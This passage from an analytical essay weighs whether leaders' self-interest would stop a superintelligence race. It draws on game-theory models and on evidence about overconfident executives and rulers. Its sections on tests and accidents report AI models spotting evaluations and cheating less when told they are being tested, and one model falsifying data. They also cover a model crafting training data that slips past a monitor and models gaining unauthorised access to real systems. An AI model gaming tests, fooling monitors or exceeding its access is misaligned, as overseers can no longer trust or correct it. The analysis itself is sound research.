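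In this model the highest score always wins, so even a small advantage is very tempting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage, at a rate called decisiveness, m. If two states are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × e), again capped at 1.

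Rivals accept more risk when luck matters less to who wins, which is when m is higher. When m is 2, a state that dropped all its precautions against an equally capable, fully careful rival would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 88 percent. Even bitter enemies don't do this, because the resulting disaster would cancel the victory. They accept a 50 percent risk of disaster when m is 4, and an 80 percent risk when m is 10. Leaders who know a reliable way to build superintelligence will therefore take more risk than leaders who are still looking for one. If the way to build it becomes clearer as superintelligence approaches, rivals will take the fewest precautions when the danger is greatest.

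Luck also affects whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. States relax when they learn they are far apart and race harder when they learn they are close. Luck weakens both reactions, but it has a larger effect on the racing.

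They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind but didn't know by how much, and they built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is a good example of a state racing against an imaginary lead, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the main danger of a missile race was war, while the model concerns accidents caused by hurried development.

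A lead also affects the side that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy risky technologies. In the model, a very hostile state that is only slightly behind will cut corners to gamble for the advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weaker or less hostile state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A lead is therefore safest when it is too large to challenge, or when the other side doesn't much mind losing.

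### When a pause is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defends something close to the self-interest argument. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests, even when the state has a rival. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but their model also shows when a moratorium would fail.

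Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing brings a 15 percent chance of disaster if the racing state wins, so s is 0.85, and pausing brings none, so s is 1. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C]

Here s is the state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is how bad a disaster is on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, and when W is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing. Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster is never worse than total defeat, but here it can be many times worse. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

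If two equal states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe victory. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time, but 15 percent of its victories are disasters. A selfish leader therefore does better by racing alone unless C is at least 1.6, meaning that a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good.

Pausing is much harder to justify when a rival is already racing. The state's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 18 percent, but the overall chance of disaster would fall only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival would usually win and might cause the disaster itself. Pausing would be worthwhile only if C were at least 8.9.

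A lead of 0.2 changes both sides' decisions. It is slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing instead of pausing, so the leader would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused and the laggard raced. The leader now pauses once C reaches about 1.35 if the laggard races, and at any C if the laggard pauses. But the laggard becomes more reckless, pausing only once C reaches 3.6 (up from 1.6) if the leader pauses, and 16.4 if the leader races.

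These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony.

| Result | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.35 |
| Subversion: the leader pauses, the laggard races | Never | C from 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
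| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A state with a clear lead will pause without any assurance from the laggard, so the two don't need to trust each other. If C is 5, for instance, equal states might race because they distrust each other, but unequal states would both pause. A lead helps less if C is 3, because the laggard would refuse to pause, whereas equal states could both pause if they trusted each other. Even if the laggard refuses, the overall chance of disaster is under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent when both states race.

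Pausing is easier when technological uncertainty (σ) is greater or the winner's advantage (W) is smaller. The thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2 with σ at 0.2, and to about 0.8 and 5.9 with W at 0.7.

### A longer life as the prize

Roussel's states can treat the drop from losing to disaster as several times worse than the drop from winning to losing, but a purely selfish leader may not be able to. Suppose Bostrom's leader has 40 years left, would live 1,400 years after winning, and would get none of the new medicine from a victorious rival. The leader would then lose 1,360 years of life if a rival won instead, and only 40 more in a disaster. C, the ratio of the second loss to the first, is about 0.03, far below the 1.6 needed for even a mutual pause between equals, so two such leaders would race.

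Selfish leaders would be much more willing to pause if they expected the winner to share the medicine. By the same formula, a leader who would get at least 860 of the 1,400 years after losing would pause if an equally strong rival also paused. A leader who would get at least 1,260 would pause even if that rival raced. So for leaders who want AI mainly so they can live longer, a believable promise to share the medicine might prevent a race that warnings about extinction would not. The promise has to cover the rival leader personally, which is difficult if the winner would like to put that leader on trial.

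This calculation can overstate how much a leader gains from pausing. Roussel's model assumes that a mutual pause still ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence and that the leader loses nothing by waiting for it, but a leader in their seventies might not live that long.

### Is the problem trust or temptation?

Some writers describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Trust can't solve this, because a side that knew its rival would hold back would still race. Others describe the race as a trust problem, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Reliable inspections could solve a trust problem, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or a change in what the sides stand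 to gain.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust problem. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military, and that states are rational and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, a rival that sees itself losing might attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's army would also be terrible, and because such an advantage implies very rapid progress, there would be little time to develop ways of controlling it. They conclude that a state that believed all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

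Fear of extinction may not be enough by itself to stop a leader from building superintelligence. In one example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, ending in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds it, but would hold back if inspections brought the 20 percent risk below 10 percent.

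Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections would be enough. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, as their argument requires, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) The low threshold depends on the payoffs they chose, but they are right that the worse a race is for both sides, the less trust each needs. They expect satellites to spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project now requires, though they concede that this would be harder if developers could spread the work across many sites or needed much less computing power.

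The opposing view seems to have its clearest statement in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report about AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. The title is stronger than the finding. In their model, the first country to build the AI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A cautious country has a probability x of beating one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

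(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 24. If c is less than 24, the country accelerates even if its rival is cautious. If c is more than 24, the countries face a trust problem in which each would stay cautious if it could count on the other to do the same. So the RAND model and *The Manhattan Trap* share a theory but differ on the numbers.

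The RAND model is more pessimistic than Roussel's because the harm, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country adds no danger by accelerating too, so it will never stay cautious alone, however large c is. In Roussel's model, a state sometimes stays cautious alone because its caution makes a disaster a little less likely. Roussel's assumption seems more realistic if the danger comes from whichever AI is built first.

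Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again in each round until someone builds the AI. A country that cheats may then lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. That threat can keep both cautious if the AI is probably many rounds away and both do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. When the AI is close, there may be no later rounds to punish cheating in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a newer RAND model that adds existential risk that accumulates over time, and also finds that such risk could create conditions for cooperation.

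A philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published in 2026, includes an option that the RAND report leaves out, which is that nobody builds superintelligence at all. If one side builds, it wins unless it loses control. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. The race is a trust problem when the probability of losing control is above

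V / (V + D)

where V is how much better winning is than the present, and D is how much worse a disaster is. If V and D are equal, the cutoff is 50 percent. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, it falls to 10 percent, and at 99 times it is 1 percent.

As the essay points out, this cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But the worse losing would be, the more a leader needs to trust the rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a leader should hold back when the rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad, the rival must be at least 62 percent likely to hold back. A leader who expects to be executed after a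 defeat therefore needs better inspections to confirm that the rival is holding back than one who expects to retire.

Trust also depends on what each side believes the other is doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that Beijing is trying to build it first, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat. This isn't proof, because a hidden Chinese project could look much the same from outside. But where the problem is trust, a mistaken belief can start a real race, and they warn that China may feel compelled to join one if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

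Rendall and colleagues are also sceptical of using a lead to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. The models of Armstrong and Roussel partly support him, since they predict that a clear leader will be more careful. Rendall and colleagues object that Washington might not use the time that way, and that China might attack before the lead became decisive, a possibility that neither model includes.

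### A leader is not a state

These models all assume that both sides hold the same view of how dangerous the AI is, or that both are well informed, which amounts to much the same thing. Roussel and the RAND researchers acknowledge this simplification. If leaders disagree about the danger, they can't rely on shared fear to restrain both sides.

The models differ more on whether anyone has to build the AI. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and RAND, someone always builds it. Roussel's states can pause, but only on the way to a safe superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman and the LessWrong essay allow the world to stay as it is. This option helps the self-interest argument if the leader is content with the present, but an ageing leader may not be. For Bostrom's leader, V is 1,360 years and D is 40, so the LessWrong essay's cutoff is 97 percent, the same as in Bostrom's simplest model without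 rivals.

Two such leaders might not even want a treaty against building. If the loser would live out their 40 years, each leader would rather have both race than both hold back, at any risk below about 94 percent. The essay calls this Deadlock. Both leaders could still gain from agreeing to build more slowly, since waiting makes the AI safer, but they would gain nothing from a permanent ban. Replying to a similar point about life extension, the essay's author said that most government decision-makers aren't taking it into account, but the heads of AI companies very well might be.

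The models also treat each country or team as a single person with a single set of interests, but a leader's interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces an election every four years, so its leaders may make short-term choices that are bad for the country. Katzke and Futerman list a third danger of the race: even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people controlling it enormous power at home, making a coup much easier. That is a reason for a democracy not to build one, but a leader who expects to be among those few people would see the power as a benefit.

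The heads of competing companies should have less to fear from losing than hostile rulers do. A chief executive who loses to another company in the same city will probably stay rich, and may well have access to the same medicine as everyone else. A purely selfish one should therefore have low enmity (e) toward rivals. But low enmity doesn't make a crowded race safe. If five teams know one another's abilities, μ is 1 and e is only 0.1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues still gives a 22 percent chance of disaster, because the top two of five teams are often close in ability.

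## Overconfidence and dangers that do not show

The models so far assume that leaders know how likely a disaster is. But real leaders act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the true risk. In Binder's model, a leader in their seventies would launch once the risk fell to about 23 percent. If the risk today is 50 percent and the leader knows it, they wait about eight years. If the same leader, with the same wish to live, wrongly believes it is 20 percent, they launch today, at more than twice the risk they would knowingly accept.

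A leader can mistake a misaligned AI for a safe one because its faults are hard to see, or because power distorts the leader's judgement and the reports that reach them. When several leaders could each build such an AI, it gets built if even one of them makes this mistake.

### Good behaviour in tests

Developers look for misalignment partly by putting an AI system in staged situations and recording what it does. A basic weakness of these tests, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that many different goals would produce the same behaviour. Training rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, but why the system does it is largely unknown. A system with unintended goals might pass every test if it could recognise when it was being tested.

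AI systems can already recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers beat its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, these results don't show that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently because of it. But models also seem to represent the distinction internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models.

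Evidence that this affects behaviour has grown since 2025. That autumn, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found little deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Apollo could not rule out that the low rate was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

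A year later, Apollo had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 percent of Apollo's samples, up from 28 percent for an older model at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because test awareness was so high and the time so short. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models, although it judged Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions.

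One small experiment shows directly that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

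Similarly, Anthropic's own analysis of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The direction of this effect matters because test awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

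If a misaligned system can recognise tests and the leader doesn't know it, a passed test will reassure the leader too much. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned, and that testing would expose such a system 80 percent of the time. A safe system always passes. When the new system passes, the leader's estimate drops to about 8 percent. But if a misaligned system would recognise most of the tests, so that testing would expose it only 20 percent of the time, the correct estimate after a pass is about 26 percent. The leader in their seventies, whose limit is 23 percent, would then launch, believing the danger is far below that limit when it is above it.

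None of this shows that today's models conceal dangerous goals. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed. One limitation it lists for this argument is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Errors before the tests begin

Training data can look harmless and still make a model misaligned, so a cautious leader who screens it may still end up with misaligned AI. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. They had Claude try to produce data that a monitor much like Anthropic's own would approve, but that would leave a small experimental model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded.

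The experiment was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of several defences. It is therefore weak evidence of how often such data turns up by accident, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment matters more for a leader who relies on AI systems to prepare training for later ones, since a misaligned system in that role might have both the skill and the motive to produce such data.

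Developers can also mislead themselves. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises mistakes that exposed the written reasoning of Anthropic's models to training pressure. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing, but training pressure on it can teach the model to produce reasoning that looks good regardless of what drives its behaviour. Redwood argues that the mistakes obscure how aligned current models are, and that general pressure to look good in training can hide many other faults in the same way.

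The same problem could affect the research meant to solve it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI systems do most of the work of aligning more capable ones. It argues that even if none of them sabotages anything, much of this work is hard to check, so it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. For a leader who wants to live, a convincing but wrong solution is much more dangerous than no solution, because a frightened leader can stop if the research has clearly failed but will go ahead with confidence if it seems to have succeeded.

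### The most optimistic actor decides

Even if each leader judges the danger reasonably well, the group may not. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everybody. This is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each actor follows its own judgement, the group will go ahead more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is the one who valued the item most highly, and so has probably paid too much.

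Suppose five actors could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one of them builds a dangerous system. To lower that chance to 10 percent, each actor would have to cut its own error rate to about 2 percent.

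Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor wants only the common good, so the curse doesn't depend on bad motives. Selfish motives don't remove it either. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill all five leaders, each has as much reason as an altruist to avoid building one, and is just as likely to misjudge whether a system can be controlled.

The curse also applies when estimates are right on average. Suppose five leaders would each accept a risk of up to 23 percent, and the true risk is 30 percent. Their estimates scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each leader has about a 24 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 23 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. Leaders who overestimate the danger can't offset this, because all they can do is wait.

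The actors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because AI companies read the same research and use many of the same tests. This makes the curse weaker. If half of each actor's 10 percent chance of error comes from a mistake that all five would make together, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 41 to about 28 percent. But shared methods also make it more likely that all five are wrong at once, in which case none of them would warn the others.

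*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that independent action has often benefited the world. It adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy, which is for actors to defer more to the group. This is a good argument against applying the remedy to everything, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because the historical record can't include an initiative that killed everyone, and society could have reversed most of the initiatives it does include.

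The example also treats the five actors as randomly chosen. People who think superintelligence would probably kill them have less reason to found a company to build it and more reason to resign from one, so those who remain will tend to think the danger is manageable. If that selection raises each actor's error rate from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead rises from 41 to 67 percent.

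Business research offers some indirect support. In a survey of 2,994 new business owners that Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published in 1988, 81 percent put their chance of success at 70 percent or better, and a third considered success certain. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor showed in a 2008 model how promotion could favor overconfident managers. When managers compete for the top job on results, those who underestimate risk take bigger gambles, and the winner is likely to be someone whose gambles happened to pay off.

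Some people enter the AI race because they are worried and hope to be more careful than whoever would otherwise win. Hinton has also said that most heads of large AI companies know the risks, which suggests that AI leaders are not all complacent. But a worried founder still has to believe that their own team can handle a technology they wouldn't trust others with. People who believe this are more likely to become AI leaders, whether or not they are right.

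### Overconfidence at the top

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured the confidence of chief executives by how they handled their own money. Executives often receive options to buy company shares at a fixed price. Since their job and reputation already depend on the company, prudent executives will usually cash in valuable options early and invest elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they kept such options until the final year before they expired. These executives were betting that the share price would keep rising, and on average the bet did not pay off.

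In a 2008 paper, they applied the measure to takeovers by 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. The odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher under an overconfident chief executive. If an ordinary executive had a 20 percent chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 29 percent. The buyer's shares also fell more around the announcement, by an average of 0.9 percent under an overconfident executive and 0.12 percent otherwise.

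An executive who holds on to options might simply enjoy risk, or know something the market doesn't. Malmendier and Tate considered both explanations and got similar results with a separate measure, based on whether the press described executives as confident or cautious. But an executive who makes a bad takeover loses some money and perhaps a job, so these results don't show that the same people would misjudge a threat to their lives.

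Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey tested judgement more directly by collecting more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from senior financial executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80 percent of the time, but did so 36 percent of the time. They were experienced and were forecasting a familiar market with a long statistical record, whereas AI leaders have no record of superintelligence to draw on.

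Leaders who go to war risk their power and sometimes their lives. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in his 2004 book *Overconfidence and War* that they tend to overrate their strength and their control over events. He compared crises that ended in war, such as 1914 and Vietnam, with the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis, which did not. In 2006 he and several colleagues ran an experiment in which about 200 people played the leaders of rival countries. Players on average expected to do better than their opponents, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack without provocation.

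The experiment is the stronger evidence of the two. Anyone who studies a lost war knows how it ended, and can easily mistake a reasonable gamble for a delusion. Two well-informed governments may also both expect to win because each has secrets that the other lacks. The players, by contrast, stated their expectations before the game. But no lives were at stake in the laboratory, and most of the players had no leadership experience.

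Overconfidence about the present system's safety will make an AI leader launch too soon, but overconfidence about how quickly their researchers will make the next system safer gives the leader more reason to wait. In Binder's model, someone in their seventies who expects the risk to fall by 30 percent a year instead of 10 would wait until it reached 9 percent instead of 23. But the same leader is likely to hold both beliefs, and one who thinks the risk is already 5 percent will launch at either rate of improvement.

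### Bad news that does not travel upwards

A ruler with perfect judgement would still depend on what other people reported. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in his 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. The more power a dictator has to punish people, the more reason those people have to hide disloyalty and unwelcome facts. The dictator can't tell real support from pretence, and using more force to find out makes people pretend more convincingly.

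Wintrobe's argument is mainly theoretical, and the behaviour it describes is hard to study because regimes rarely open their internal files. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen got access to some for a 2018 study of China. They compared complaints that citizens had posted online with the reports that a monitoring agency then sent to higher officials. The agency did little outright falsification, but it systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage. The higher authorities had set up this channel to learn about misconduct, and anyone could read the complaints online.

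Published figures are less informative on this point. Luis Martínez compared official economic growth with satellite records of growth in night-time light, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. Officials deceiving their ruler may account for some of that, but rulers surely also inflate the figures themselves to mislead everyone else.

People working on an AI project have similar reasons to stay silent. An engineer who reports a worrying result may expose a problem in a colleague's work or delay something the ruler has promised. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each passes it on 70 percent of the time, only 24 percent of warnings reach the ruler. Even a ruler who trained as an engineer can't assess a test result that a subordinate has left out. Chief executives have a milder version of this problem, because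 they can dismiss people but not imprison them.

### Accidents, time and honest advice

However, Rohin Shah expected small early failures to correct mistaken beliefs, and events in 2026 partly support him. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic afterwards raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for two later models.

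Accidents do change minds, at least slightly, but a company can miss one even when it has access to every record and an obvious interest in knowing. One of the four incidents, in which Anthropic's model broke into someone else's system, happened in January, and Anthropic learned of it only in August. Anthropic had already found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search had missed the set containing the fourth. Staff came across it while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

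Accidents also reveal only the kinds of failure that happen early. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no small accidents to learn from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A long run without disaster can also make leaders less careful. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AI would make people complacent, just as they think the absence of nuclear war has made people complacent about deterrence.

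A leader who is far ahead of all rivals has more time to test. The earlier system had a 30 percent chance of being misaligned, and the tests would expose misalignment only 20 percent of the time. If each of ten rounds of testing is an independent chance to catch the problem, passing them all lowers the correct estimate to about 4 percent. If the system recognises the same features in every round, the leader learns nothing from the nine extra rounds, and the estimate stays at 26 percent. The extra time therefore helps if researchers use it to invent different kinds of test or examine the system's internal workings, but repeating the old tests may only make the leader more confident.

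A leader has to be worried about the risk to use the time at all. One who believes the risk is 8 percent sees no need for ten more rounds, however long the lead.

Fear might also persuade a leader to seek honest advice, and here the evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic asked METR to review the misalignment section of its *Risk Report*, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This kind of veto is a serious problem for the public, who would never see a suppressed review, but less of a problem for the company's leaders, who would already have read it.

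METR had limited access when it advised Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could find flaws in the argument but not facts that the report left out. They expect different terms in future. Pan and Chen's findings suggest why access matters, because the officials they studied were unreliable sources when they had ties to the people they were reporting on. A frightened autocrat could in principle hire outsiders, let them see everything and guarantee their safety. But the guarantee would depend on the autocrat's word, and advisers who know what happened to the last person who brought bad news may not believe it.

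Even honest advisers may also be unable to tell a leader whether a model is aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable. A leader who wants to live should treat such a refusal as a reason to wait, but an overconfident leader can just as easily take it to mean that nobody has found anything wrong.

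## Studies of risk-taking and time horizons in rulers and executives

A leader who sees the danger clearly still has to decide how much risk to accept. Häggström guessed that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying for the prospect of a thousand years of life. But if the people who run AI companies or govern nuclear powers are bolder or less patient than most, or differ widely from one another, self-interest might restrain some of them and not others.

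Nobody seems to have measured how much risk of death a president or chief executive would accept for a much longer life. Researchers have instead studied the risks such people take in wars, takeovers and hobbies.

### Executives with a taste for danger

Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, gave senior executives personality tests and found that chief executives were significantly more optimistic and risk-tolerant than the general public. Such tests usually infer risk tolerance from hypothetical gambles over income, and the answers can be converted into γ, the measure of risk aversion in Jones's model. Someone who would only just accept a coin toss that either doubles their lifetime income or cuts it by a third has a γ of 2. A bolder person, who would risk losing up to half, has a γ of 1. When Jones's AI offers only wealth, the first person accepts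 a total extinction risk of 4 percent and the second accepts 33 percent. Fairly ordinary differences in temperament could therefore greatly change how much extinction risk a leader would accept.

Harvey also described "considerable variation among CEOs" in the Fuqua School of Business's *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk*. Suppose five leaders all know that the risk of an AI disaster is 20 percent, and their risk tolerances are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each leader has about an 11 percent chance of being willing to launch, and there is a 43 percent chance that at least one of them is, even though none of them underestimates the risk.

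Surveys are weak evidence of executives' willingness to take risks, because few executives answer them and respondents lose nothing on a hypothetical gamble. A pilot's licence is a better sign of willingness to risk death, since private flying is more than 300 times as likely to be fatal as airline travel, according to the University of Oregon's *Risky Business*. The finance researchers Cain and McKeon compared 179 chief executives who flew small aircraft with more than 2,900 who did not. At the median, the pilots' companies had about 15 percent higher leverage, meaning more debt relative to their size, and were 1.34 times as likely to buy other companies, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Flying CEOs*.

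People who like physical danger also seem to take more risks in business, though probably not reliably. When Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked some 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in driving, money, health and other areas, the answers for any two areas typically correlated at only about 0.5.

The risk these pilots accept is also small in absolute terms. American private flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, so someone who flies 100 hours a year runs a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent. Under Binder's rule, a leader in their seventies would accept a risk of 23 percent. The pilots also weren't simply reckless, since their takeovers tended to turn out better than other executives'.

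Early experience may explain some of the differences between executives. *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk‐Loving* relates company policy to deaths from natural disasters in the county where the chief executive was born. Executives from places with a moderate number of deaths took more risks, and their companies had 3.4 percent higher leverage, but those from the worst-hit places were more cautious. Perhaps people who come through a disaster unharmed see danger as survivable. Rohin Shah hoped that small AI failures would frighten developers into taking care. If AI leaders react as these executives did, coming through a few failures unharmed could make them bolder.

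Founders may be bolder than hired managers. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reported in 2009 that large American companies still run by their founders spent more on research and equipment than other companies. But boards rarely fire founders, so founders can take on projects that need years to produce returns. Their higher spending may therefore reflect job security as much as boldness.

### Narcissists and their press

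The evidence only partly supports narcissistic executives' reputation for wild gambles. In *It's all about me*, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of American computer companies between 1992 and 2004. They couldn't give the executives a personality test, so they estimated narcissism from the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, their prominence in press releases, their use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and their pay compared with that of the next executive down. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies had more extreme results, both good and bad.

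Chatterjee and Hambrick later studied risk more directly in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), using one sample of 152 chief executives and another of 131 large takeovers. Narcissists did not take more risks overall in either sample, but they reacted more strongly to praise. Buyers usually pay a premium over the target's share price, and one highly favourable press article about the chief executive in the previous year was associated with a higher premium. The premium rose from 28 to 35 percent for less narcissistic chief executives and from 29 to 43 percent for highly narcissistic ones.

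In the first sample, narcissists also responded less to their companies' actual results. Other executives cut back after poor performance, but narcissists did not. The second sample did not confirm this. If the first result holds for AI leaders, a narcissist would learn less from failures and be most dangerous just after a success.

Newer work makes all these numbers less certain. Honsová et al. combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the apparent effects of narcissism depended heavily on how researchers measured it. Narcissism was often associated with slightly worse company performance when executives rated themselves and slightly better performance when other people rated them. There was no consistent pattern when researchers used indirect signs such as photographs and signatures. Those signs may reflect something other than narcissism. For example, a company might use a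 large photograph of its boss only because the boss is its best-known asset.

### Rulers who had gambled before

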